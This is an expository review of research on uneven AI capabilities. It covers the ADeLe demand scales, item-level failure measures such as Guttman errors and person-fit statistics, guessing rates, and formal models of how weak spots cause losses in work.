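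The levels are meant to have the same meaning on every scale. At level L, a random group of 10ᴸ people should have at least a 95% chance of including someone who can answer. This implies that about 3% of people can answer a level 2 question, 0.3% a level 3 question and 0.03% a level 4 question. The levels seem to match real people only loosely, though. The knowledge scales put secondary-school material at level 3, and surely more than 0.3% of people can answer a typical secondary-school question. If the levels are off by different amounts on different scales, a model that scores 4 in one ability and 3 in another may not be uneven compared with people.

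Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and three examples for each level. Five people rated a sample and settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, scored 0.83, so the method doesn't depend on one company's model.

The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to check what 14 benchmarks measure. For each benchmark, it listed the abilities the benchmark was claimed to measure and those it measured in practice. For nine of the 14, no ability was on both lists. SciBench, a set of university science problems, had the most overlap, with two of the five abilities listed appearing on both. The team's standard is its own and is strict, but the results are a reason to distrust any profile that treats a benchmark's name as the name of an ability.

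### From ratings to an ability score

To score a model on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only questions that are rated no higher on any other scale. For natural science at level 3, they would use questions rated 3 on natural science and at most 3 on everything else. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

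Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, has a natural science ability of 4.3. It should therefore correctly answer half the questions at level 4.3, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Its average accuracy on the natural science questions was 62%. If the researchers had included 500 copies of each level 5 question, the model's accuracy would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Unlike a factor score, the ability score also doesn't change when new models are added, because it comes only from the model's own answers.

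Choosing questions this way can make an uneven model look too even. Suppose a model is strong in logic but very weak in chemistry, and it gets a question wrong that is rated 4 for logic and 3 for chemistry. The failure lowers its logic score, because logic is the question's highest demand, even though the chemistry caused the failure. The question doesn't count toward the chemistry score, so the profile doesn't record the weakness there.

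Scores above 5 are less trustworthy because the battery has no levels above 5. To fit the curve, the researchers assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20 and give that point half the weight. The strongest recent models score above 5 on every scale, so the measured differences between them depend a good deal on this assumption. Measuring those differences properly would require harder questions.

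### The profiles of 15 models

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, from OpenAI's early Babbage and Davinci to o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models were better at logic and quantities, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. Only about 300 questions required much of this last ability, so that result is uncertain.

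Small models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model combined fairly strong reasoning with weak knowledge. Such a model might be a reasonable choice for checking an argument when all the facts are supplied, but a poor one for answering medical questions from memory.

The demands that best predicted failure also differed between model families. The 2026 version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues) ranks the demands by how much worse the predictions become when each demand's values are shuffled. Logic ranked second for the Llama models and natural science ranked fourth for the small DeepSeek models, but neither was in the other family's top ten. This fits their profiles, since failures should depend on what a model is relatively bad at.

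### Working out one prediction

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same abilities. They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is 2 and the question requires 4.

They also give a formula for calculating a probability from any profile. It subtracts each demand from the matching ability and applies σ, the same S-shaped function as before:

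| Ability | Model's score | Question's demand | Difference | σ(difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.73 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | +3 | 0.95 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | +2 | 0.88 |

If the question has four answer options, the chance of guessing correctly adds a fifth value, 0.25. The formula then takes a generalized mean of the values:

S = [(x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)/n]^(1/r)

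With r = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of r give the weakest ability more influence. Zhou and colleagues found that r = 0.25 best separated successes from failures. Here it gives 0.49, compared with 0.59 for the ordinary average. The formula therefore gives the model about an even chance of answering the question correctly, although the second ability alone suggests that the model will probably fail.

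The problem is worse with all 18 scales. Suppose a model is three levels above the demand on 17 of them and three levels below on the last. For a question with four options, the formula gives an 80% chance of success because the 17 strengths outweigh the one weakness. But σ(−3) is only 0.05, so if the last ability is essential, the model would mostly have to guess. The formula is useful for ranking questions by risk, but its probabilities will tend to be too high for a model with a few severe weaknesses.

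### How accurate the predictions are

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues train a separate random forest to predict each model's success. A random forest combines many decision trees and can learn that one unmet demand is enough to cause failure. They compare these predictors with two others that use the question's text instead of the ratings. One is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to predict success, and the other is a random forest that uses numerical summaries of the words.

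The table gives two measures for each. The first is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The second, in brackets, is the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word summaries |
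|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.11) |

The predictor's advantage over the trained Llama is clearest on new benchmarks. On new tasks it is only slightly better at telling successes from failures, as *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* also notes, and most of its advantage is in calibration. Calibration matters to anyone who wants to set a limit on risk, because if the predictor gives a set of answers a 95% chance of success, about 95% of them should be right. Once the ratings exist, training the predictor for one model also takes only about four seconds on a laptop, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the trained Llama.

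The 2025 version did worst on reasoning models facing new benchmarks. For o1, its score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, hardly better than the trained Llama's 0.70. For GPT-4o, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues blame this on a shortage of very hard questions and training data that covers too few combinations of demands. Either explanation could be right, and better data would help with both problems. But nearly all leading models now reason before answering, so 0.71 is probably a better guide than the average of 0.75 to how the 2025 version would do on them.

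When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, a predictor using only that rating did surprisingly well, scoring about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. The full set of ratings adds about 0.11 on new tasks and 0.05 on new benchmarks. This comparison resembles a test of incremental validity, with overall difficulty in place of the average score. It suggests that the mix of demands contains useful information, but some of the gain may come from unguessability, which concerns the question's format. A predictor using only atypicality, volume and unguessability scored 0.70 on new tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks.

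Demand ratings can't be used to predict when a model will answer one phrasing of a question correctly and another incorrectly, because both phrasings would normally get the same demand levels. ADeLe is therefore better suited to measuring unevenness between abilities than the differences between similar-looking items that Gans and others describe.

The predictions could still be useful before a model answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest sending a risky question to a different model or refusing it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to estimate risk in advance and to examine when other signs of an unreliable answer work or fail.

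### Predicting failures is not the same as scatter predicting failures

ADeLe shows that knowing where a model is weak helps predict which questions it will get wrong. It does not show that a model with more scatter in its ability profile gets more questions wrong, or that its failures are more surprising.

Take two models with two abilities each. One has scores of 3 and 3, and the other has 5 and 1. They have the same level, but the first has no scatter. Assume for simplicity that a model succeeds whenever both its abilities exceed the demands:

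| Demands of the question | Even model (3, 3) | Uneven model (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 0 and 2 | Succeeds | Fails |
| 2 and 2 | Succeeds | Fails |

The even model fails less often if the three kinds of question are equally common, but more often if most questions are of the first kind. Someone who knew both profiles could predict every result in the table, but a jaggedness index isn't enough to predict any of them because it measures only the amount of scatter.

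Zhou and colleagues fit a separate predictor to each model's answers, so their main results can't show whether models with high scatter fail more often. Testing that would require comparing models while controlling for their average ability and their scores on the relevant task, and 15 models are far too few.

A failure that ADeLe predicts with 90% confidence could still surprise someone who has only seen the model do well. A product warning based on the ratings could reduce such surprises, but the fact that a computer can predict a failure accurately doesn't show that people would predict it too.

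### Whether human categories fit models

Human abilities group together partly because of how brains develop and how schools teach. Models learn differently, so their skills may not group the same way. Zhou and colleagues accept part of this objection. They regard reasoning and comprehension as meaningful for machines, but they left working memory and processing speed out of ADeLe because they consider them uninformative. Hendrycks and colleagues include both among their ten abilities. The box test suggests that ADeLe's choice is safer, at least for a score described simply as memory.

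The accuracy of ADeLe's predictions doesn't prove that its 18 scales are the right ones. A predictor using only six of the 19 ratings scored 0.74 on new benchmarks, almost the same as the full set. Merging related scales into 11 broader ones gave 0.75. Two different lists of abilities could therefore predict failures equally well. The ADeLe Team says that which list researchers start with matters little as long as they check it against real results.

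Not every list of abilities works equally well. Predictors based on Bloom's taxonomy (a ranking of learning goals that teachers use) and on a list of six uses for language models each scored 0.66 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.84 for ADeLe. Both schemes are much cruder than ADeLe, so the comparison is better evidence that detail helps than that any particular detailed list is correct.

A profile can be used to predict a model's errors or to explain its weaknesses to the people deploying it. A category is good for prediction if it improves the predictions, whatever its name. But if a hospital is told that a model is "weak at planning", the name has to be right, because staff will use it to decide what else the model can't do. Using the name this way requires evidence that several different planning tests agree, as De Jong's results on fluid reasoning suggested for children.

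### From test questions to practical work

Passing a test of an ability may not mean that a model can use it at work. Haznitrama and colleagues compared each of their three tests with a benchmark that seemed to need the same ability:

| Test | Related benchmark | Correlation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices, with pictures | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 0.87 | 6 |
| Finding tokens in boxes, text version | Answering questions about long passages | 0.43 | 10 |
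| Adapting to rule changes, text version | Switching between tasks in a conversation | 0.24 | 10 |

The high correlation is between two kinds of visual puzzle, neither of which closely resembles a job. The other two comparisons are closer to ordinary use, but their correlations are weak enough to be due to chance. The average score on all three tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, so the tests reflect general ability. There is less evidence that a particular strength on these tests carries over to a particular kind of work.

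ADeLe does better on this point because it predicts results on questions the model has never seen, including whole benchmarks left out of training. But these are still text questions that a computer can grade. Zhou and colleagues say their battery doesn't cover images, robotics or navigation, and includes few tests of working as an agent. None of the 18 scales would obviously have detected Mollick's 204-section rulebook.

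The drop from 0.84 on familiar tasks to 0.75 on new benchmarks also occurred within a fairly narrow range of exam-like questions, and the drop from exams to work could easily be larger. A hospital could check this for its own work by rating a few hundred real scheduling requests, recording the model's predicted success on each, and comparing the predictions with how many of the rotas its staff could use.

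## Failures on easy items

Two models might both score 90% on medical questions, but one misses questions about the rarest diseases, while the other misses a random tenth of all the questions, including some that any first-year student could answer. The second model's errors would surprise users far more. To tell the models apart, evaluators need their answers to individual items and a measure of each item's difficulty.

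### Guttman errors

On an ideal test, anyone who passes an item would also pass every easier one. A Guttman error, named after the psychologist Louis Guttman, is a pair of items that breaks this rule because the test-taker fails the easier one and passes the harder one. Here two invented models answer ten questions, ordered from easiest to hardest, with 1 for a right answer:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total | Guttman errors |
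|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 17 |

Model A has only one error, because it fails question 7 but passes question 8, which is harder. Model B's failure on question 1 produces seven errors, one for each harder question it passes. Its failures on questions 3 and 6 add six and four more.

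With r right answers out of n, the largest possible count is r(n − r), which is 21 here. Dividing each model's count by this maximum gives a normed index of 0.05 for model A and 0.81 for model B. A test-taker whose right answers were unrelated to difficulty would average 0.5.

People score well above zero on the normed index. Sideridis, Ghamdi and Zamil (2023), in *Contrasting multistage and computer-based testing*, analysed 627 people's answers to 44 mathematics questions from a Saudi university admissions test. The index averaged 0.36 in the low-ability group, 0.32 in the middle group and 0.31 in the high-ability group. A model with an index of 0.3 on that test would be no more erratic than these people were on average.

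The count also gives every reversal the same weight, although failing an item that 55% of people pass is not very surprising. An alternative called U3 weights each item by ln(π/(1 − π)), where π is the share of people who pass it. Failing an item that 95% pass therefore counts for much more (a weight of 2.9) than failing one that 55% pass (0.2).

### Person-fit statistics

Item response theory makes allowance for luck. It gives each item a curve for the probability of a right answer:

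P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is ability, b is difficulty, a sets how steeply the curve rises, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. Someone whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3, so even a perfectly regular test-taker will fail some easy items.

A person-fit statistic measures whether a set of answers is less likely than the curves predict. One version, Z_h, adds up the log probabilities of the answers given, subtracts the total expected at that ability, and divides by the standard deviation. Failing an item with a 95% chance of success adds −3.0 to the total, compared with −0.05 for passing it. Researchers usually flag values below −1.96.

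Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, calculated Z_h for 71 language models on medical exam questions in 11 topics. They found flagged patterns at every level of accuracy, though more often among weak models. The weak models' flagged patterns mostly contained several right answers to questions that fewer than 20% of models could answer. On a multiple-choice test, these could be lucky guesses. Z_h alone doesn't distinguish a surprising success from a surprising failure.

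Luo and colleagues also compared success rates across levels of difficulty. GPT-5's rate fell steadily as questions got harder, to 66% on the hardest. OpenAI's Codex Mini, which ranked third overall, got 88.5% of the easiest questions right and 98.1% of the next easiest. They suggest that models that do worse on the easiest questions are responding to the surface format of a question. But at least 20 of the 71 models did no better on the easiest questions than on the next group, and for some the gap was a percentage point or less, so a few odd questions may be partly responsible.

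Person-fit statistics can also show when answers are too regular. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) applied one to questionnaires about digital skills and found suspiciously predictable answers about mobile devices in 53% of the model-written records and 37% of the human ones.

The medical study estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that every model failed would count as hard even if any nurse could answer it. Like factor analysis, this method hides weaknesses that all the models share. Finding failures that would surprise a person requires measuring how hard the questions are for people.

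### The 2024 study of larger models

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text-editing tasks. They scored each question's difficulty for humans from 0 to 100, using volunteers' expectations to estimate the percentage of people who would fail it.

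Models failed more often on questions that people found harder. But neither greater size nor training on human feedback gave them a range of easy questions that they always answered correctly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% even at the easiest level, after allowing for guessing on the science questions. The clearest exception was GPT-4 in science, which was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

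The study separated wrong answers from avoidance, which included refusals and replies that didn't answer the question. Early models avoided many questions and GPT-4 avoided almost none, so wrong answers made up a growing share of failures. Avoidance did not rise reliably with difficulty. Much of the early models' avoidance was text that made no sense as an answer, so it is little evidence of caution. However, users are unlikely to act on such text, whereas they can miss a plausible wrong answer.

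These models are obsolete, and Zhou and colleagues left out systems that use tools or reason at length. Later studies have repeated the comparison with human difficulty using reasoning models.

### Whether reasoning models fail where people do

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, with failure rates from hundreds of thousands of examinees. The human failure rate explained 27% of the variation in how often models answered a question correctly without extended reasoning, and 18% with it.

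Reasoning made the errors of weak models follow human difficulty more closely, but had the opposite effect on strong models. For Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, a rise of 10 percentage points in the human failure rate went with a rise of 4.4 points in the model's failure rate without reasoning and 8.8 points with it. For leading models such as GPT-5.1, reasoning reduced the figure to less than 4 points. Some of that reduction was inevitable, because a model that gets nearly everything right makes too few errors for its failure rate to rise much with human difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 99.4%, which leaves about two mistakes.

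Reasoning also caused some failures on easier questions. Among the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of examinees failed, Qwen3-VL-32B usually solved 11 without reasoning and usually failed them with it. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern on four. Not all of these questions are easy, since more than half of examinees failed some of them. The set also excludes the exam's easiest questions, those worth two points, because nobody publishes failure rates for them. Failures on those questions would be the most surprising. Park and colleagues also propose an index of whether reasoning helps most on hard questions, but their formula and their opening illustration seem to give its sign opposite meanings.

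*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drift on American competition problems. The researchers trained a simple predictor, called a probe, to estimate GPT-OSS-20B's success from its internal activity just before it answered. The correlation between the probe's predicted difficulty and difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning setting to about 0.45 at the highest. But the probe also became less accurate at higher settings, which could account for some of the drop.

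In everyday inference, by contrast, models tend to fail the questions that people also find hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) covers 160 questions about inferring the most likely explanation. The share of models that answered a question correctly correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did. On questions that at least three-quarters of the models failed, people were right only 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Some of those questions may have debatable answers, which would make people and models appear to fail together.

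Perhaps models make more mistakes on the questions people find harder only until they become much better than people at that kind of task. Training on automatically checked answers has put models far ahead of people in mathematics, and the few mistakes they still make there are not necessarily on the questions people find hard.

### Ordinary wording and small changes

Easy items with a catch are harder for users to recognise. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) fits item response curves to 12 models' answers to commonsense questions that contain traps, such as a missing prerequisite. How natural a question sounded had a correlation of only −0.06 with its difficulty, so users get almost no warning from the wording. The models also failed on different questions, so experience with one model may be a poor guide to another. Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with the other models'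 failures.

Rewording a question can also change the result. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 3 and found that larger models and reasoning gave more consistent answers to paraphrases, though considerable instability remained. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5's score fell by 18.3% when the test required it to follow all ten slightly different versions of an instruction instead of one. A model that failed each version independently only 2% of the time would pass all ten 82% of the time, so the drop alone doesn't show whether a few versions were especially difficult or the model made occasional mistakes on all of them.

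### Causes in small models

Aatish Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order (*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, 2026). The model learned from a million random boards, each with a full solution, and then solved 99.9% of new random boards. But it failed on a board one move from completion, and on a board that was already solved it made several moves instead of stopping. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

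The model fails on easy boards because they are extremely rare. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would most likely include none. Each training solution passes through nearly solved positions at the end, but the model had almost never had to start from one. A test on random boards would miss the problem for the same reason, and Bhatia found it only by deliberately choosing easy boards.

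Rarity doesn't fully explain the failures in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*. Ioannis Tsiokos trained small networks on a game with known rules. Each round shows a board whose first slot has a low, neutral or high total. A high total switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a neutral total leaves it unchanged. The mode sets the odds for the next board, so a network has to keep track of it to predict well. When the mode is off, the next total has a 50% chance of being low, 25% of being neutral and 25% of being high. When it is on, the chances are 25% for low, 25% for neutral and 50% for high.

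On ordinary sequences, the networks' average error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that uses only the current board. Tsiokos then constructed sequences of one low or high board followed by up to eight neutral ones. The worst predictions on these misplaced about 25% of the probability. That is exactly the difference between the two sets of odds, so the network was predicting as if the mode were reversed. Long neutral runs hardly affect the average because a run of eight follows a given board only about once in 65,000 times.

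Several further experiments looked for causes:

- **Cutoffs:** Three networks misread 473 boards between them, out of 24,435 each. For 433 of those boards, the first slot's total was within one unit of a cutoff between categories.
- **Noisy training data:** Training on the exact odds instead of one random outcome reduced the misreadings from 58 and 328 to 2 and 1 in two networks, but raised them from 87 to 149 in the third.
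- **Access to a skill:** Networks that also learned to calculate the totals made fewer misreadings when the result fed directly into the prediction. The reduction ranged from 1.3-fold to 17-fold.
- **Later training:** A component that calculated totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases got between 5 and 518 right after a single training step on the prediction task.

Adding long neutral runs to the training data didn't eliminate the failures either. Of 42 failures that Tsiokos examined closely, 19 remained unexplained. The networks have only about 40,000 parameters, and most conditions had three networks, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to commercial models. But the experiments show that a network can have a skill and fail to use it, and that further training can damage a previously perfect skill.

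Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, found another reversal in commercial models. They inserted spaces inside the words of contracts, code and mathematics problems, then asked models to spot lines missing from a document. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku generally did worst with moderate damage and partly recovered when a space separated every letter. Models read text in chunks called tokens, which are mostly whole words in clean text and single letters in fully broken text. Tong and colleagues think a mixture of the two disrupts both ways of reading. More regular spacing greatly reduced the drop in performance on contracts and mathematics, which supports this explanation. Scanned documents often have moderate damage of this kind, so testing only clean and fully broken text could miss the worst case.

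### Whether models signal their weak spots

A weakness is less dangerous if the model's output reveals it. If a model answers a question about a drug's interactions with "I don't know", the pharmacist takes a minute to look them up. If it gives a made-up answer, the pharmacist has to notice the mistake, and is less likely to check the answer when the question looks easy.

Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The guessing rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. This is close to the ratio that Zhou and colleagues used in 2024. The firm published the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the rates for the other three models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).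 The last two columns show what these rates would mean for a user if every model got 60 of 100 questions right, which is an invented figure.

| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 23.6 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20.0 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4.4 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1.6 | 3% |

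If the models were equally accurate, the first would give about 15 times as many wrong answers as the last. The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4% and 59% is too large to dismiss. The gap also shows that making models more capable doesn't have to make them guess often.

A low guessing rate has limits as a safety measure. A model could achieve one by declining too often, including on questions it would have answered correctly. A model can also decline only if it has some signal that it is likely to be wrong, and Bhatia's puzzle model had none, at least in its move probabilities. A test of obscure facts may also be a poor predictor of how a model handles trick questions, where it may not detect any difficulty.

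A model's internal activity can sometimes be used to predict failures that aren't apparent from its answers. In the mathematics tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, a probe of GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 78% of the time at low reasoning effort. At high effort this fell to 64%, while the model's success rate rose from 87% to 92%. A more flexible probe still reached 76% at high effort, so much of the information remained but was harder to extract. The probes predicted failure better than how hard the questions are for humans did, so a developer could use them to send risky questions elsewhere. Users see these signals only if the developer builds them into the product.

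### What a scatter index misses

A jaggedness index uses one score per domain, so it is the same whether a model's errors are on the hardest questions or the easiest. If the benchmark gives zero for both declining and guessing wrong, the index is also the same whichever the model does. Item-level records show whether the failed questions were hard or easy and whether the model declined or guessed. Both affect whether a failure takes someone by surprise.

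The normed Guttman index can't replace a count of failures. A model that misses only the easiest of 100 questions has the maximum index of 1.0, while one that misses 30 at random averages 0.5, even though it is bound to miss more of the easy questions. Luo and colleagues recommend checking for reversals in difficulty before any high-stakes use, but they didn't test whether models with such reversals make more mistakes in clinical work.

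A simpler measure is the failure rate on questions that nearly everyone gets right, with wrong answers and refusals counted separately. This takes many questions, since even 3,000 without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in a thousand. The evaluator also has to write easy questions deliberately. For a hospital's staff rotas, these might include a week with no absences, a ward with one nurse, or a rota that is already complete and needs no changes.

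## Formal models of how unevenness causes losses

How much harm a weak spot does in a workplace depends on whether people know about it and check for it. A few researchers have built simple mathematical models of this, in which unevenness does the most harm when nobody knows where the weak spots are and can even be an advantage when people do know. Most of the models' predictions remain untested.

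### A bridge with uneven spans

Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answers at scattered points. For a task between two of those points, it draws a straight line from one known answer to the other. This is the best available guess, because the true answer wanders randomly in between. If the task is a distance a from the known point on one side and b from the known point on the other, the expected squared error is

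ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at the known points and peaks midway between them, at a quarter of the gap's length. It averages a sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares this to a bridge whose pylons are the known points. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

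In the basic model, the user sees only the AI's average quality and must use it for every task or for none. Using the AI on a task is worth 1 − error/q, and not using it is worth 0. The stakes parameter q is large when mistakes do little harm and small when they do a lot. With q = 1, the engineer's figure gives an average error of 5/6 and a gain of 0.17 per task. The walker's average error is 6.8/6, so using the AI everywhere loses 0.13 per task.

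The general result assumes that the known points fall at random with density λ. The mean gap is then 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected error is a sixth of that, so a user without local information should adopt the AI only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ)

If the points were evenly spaced at the same density, the threshold would be half as high. For any spacing, the experienced gap is the mean gap times 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation of the gaps. On the bridge, the mean gap is 5 and CV is 0.6, so the experienced gap is 5 × 1.36 = 6.8.

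This is a theoretical reason, though a narrow one, to expect a measure of scatter to predict losses. The gaps lie between individual tasks, so an index with one score per domain can't measure them. The penalty also disappears if the evaluator samples tasks the way users encounter them, because the average score then already includes it. A user whose losses are proportional to the error would then learn nothing from scatter beyond what the average shows.

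Scatter matters beyond the average error when large errors do disproportionate harm. Gans represents this by adding a penalty proportional to the squared error divided by q, where a lower q means higher stakes. Suppose one model has an error of 1 on a tenth of tasks and none on the rest, while another has an error of 0.12 on every task. The first has the lower average error, 0.10, but if the penalty has a weight of 1, it is the better choice only when q is above about 4.3. Below that, the steadier model is better.

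### More knowledge or a better map

A developer can improve the bridge by adding pylons, and their position matters a lot. The last column gives the value per task of using the AI everywhere when q = 1.

| Pylons added to each 10-metre section | Spans | Mean span | Experienced span | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 8 | 5.0 | 6.8 | −0.13 |
| One, in the short span | 1, 1, 8 | 3.3 | 6.6 | −0.10 |
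| One, in the long span | 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 | +0.40 |
| Two, one in each span | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 | +0.43 |

An evaluator who averages the spans would credit a pylon equally in either place. A developer trying to improve that average therefore has no reason to fix the worst gap first, though doing so achieves nearly as much as adding two pylons.

In Gans's model, scaling up an AI system adds known points at random. Every gap tends to shrink, but the long ones stay just as long relative to the mean gap. He offers this as an explanation of why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve. This result follows directly from the assumption that new knowledge arrives at random. Developers who collect data on known failures would make the gaps more even.

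The alternative to more knowledge is a better map of where the model works, which Gans calls calibration. With q = 1, a user who could see the pylons would use the AI on all of each short span and within 1.17 metres of either end of each long one. This covers 43% of tasks and is worth 0.24 per task, averaged over all tasks. A bridge with equal spans of 6.8 metres has the same average error but would be worth only 0.17 to this user, so the uneven model is better for a user with a good map.

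The map is most valuable when the AI is almost good enough to use everywhere. At the adoption threshold in the general model, a user without a map gains nothing, while one with a perfect map gains about 0.34 per task. Gans similarly finds that requiring workers to check whether each answer is reliable is worthwhile if the burden of checking is smaller than the losses it prevents, which are 0.38 per task on the original bridge. That limit is right for workers who would otherwise have to use the AI for everything, but it falls to 0.24 for workers who are free to refuse the AI.

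Users usually have to find out for themselves where an AI is reliable. Gans models a user who tests the AI on one task after another and assumes that it is about equally reliable on similar tasks. He derives an upper bound on how uncertain the user can remain about the AI's reliability on any task. If reliability varies irregularly from task to task, halving the bound takes about 4 times as many tests when tasks differ along one dimension and about 64 times as many when they differ along five. Users could learn faster than the bound implies, but the calculation suggests why someone might soon learn when to trust an AI tool with one standard form and still be unsure about trusting it with open-ended work.

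A cautious user who uses the AI only where it seems safe gets no evidence about other tasks, and may never discover that a new version has become good at them. Gans assumes that updates never make a model worse at anything. That is doubtful, because further training destroyed a skill that Tsiokos's small networks had performed perfectly. If updates can make a model worse at some tasks, users who rely on what they learned from an older version may also trust the new one where it has become weak.

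### Weak points of the bridge model

The inspection paradox depends on tasks arriving evenly along the line. But users may mostly bring common tasks, which training data probably cover best. If 80% of the walking were on the 2-metre spans, the average experienced span would be 3.2 metres, and the engineer's estimate of 5 metres would be too pessimistic. Gans recommends weighting benchmark scores by records of actual use, which would show whether the estimate is too pessimistic or too optimistic for a particular product.

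Real tasks also differ in more than one way. In several dimensions, the gaps become regions, and a random task is still more likely to fall in a large one. But the factor 1 + CV² may not apply, because the error then depends on the region's shape and on how answers vary within it.

The formal model assumes that a user without a map can't check any answers, which is often too pessimistic. A programmer can run the code, and some AI models decline to answer many of the questions they would get wrong. Gans suggests treating such cases as a noisy map, somewhere between blind use and perfect calibration.

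The model also fits differences between areas of knowledge better than it fits sudden failures after a small rewording, even though those failures are part of its motivation. The expected error is small near a known point, so a rewording can cause a large error only if it moves the task far from that point.

Gans does not test the model on data. A direct test would compare an AI system's failure rate on a random sample of real requests with its failure rate on a benchmark that weights every topic equally. Gans's model predicts a higher failure rate on the real requests, especially for systems with patchy coverage.

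### A chain of ten steps

Many jobs fail if any one step fails. If an AI agent has to complete ten steps and has an independent 95% chance of succeeding at each, it completes the job 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9% of the time. If it instead succeeds 99% of the time on nine steps and 59% on the tenth, the average is still 95%, but it completes the job only 0.99⁹ × 0.59 = 53.9% of the time. For a given average, the agent is most likely to complete the job when its chance of success is the same at every step.

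Next, suppose a person can take over one step and does it perfectly:

| Who does the work | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all ten steps | 59.9% | 53.9% |
| Person takes one step at random | 63.0% | 58.1% |
| Person takes the AI's weakest step | 63.0% | 91.4% |

An uneven model does five or six percentage points worse than an even one when nobody knows where its weak step is, but 28 points better when people do know.

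Without that knowledge, the average success rate matters more than the scatter. If the AI succeeds 97% of the time on five steps and 93% on the other five, the job succeeds 59.7% of the time, almost the same as with ten steps at 95%. Even the 59% step lowers the job's success rate by less than raising every step from 95% to 96% would increase it. An index of scatter would therefore add little to the average in predicting how often such chains fail, unless it identified models with a very weak step.

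*On Jaggedness* uses a similar model in which each step goes to the person or the AI, whichever is better at it. Companies could then benefit long before the AI's worst skill matches a person's. But this requires work whose steps can be separated. If a step the AI does badly can't be separated from several it does well, the company has to accept the AI's weakness or give up its help with all of them.

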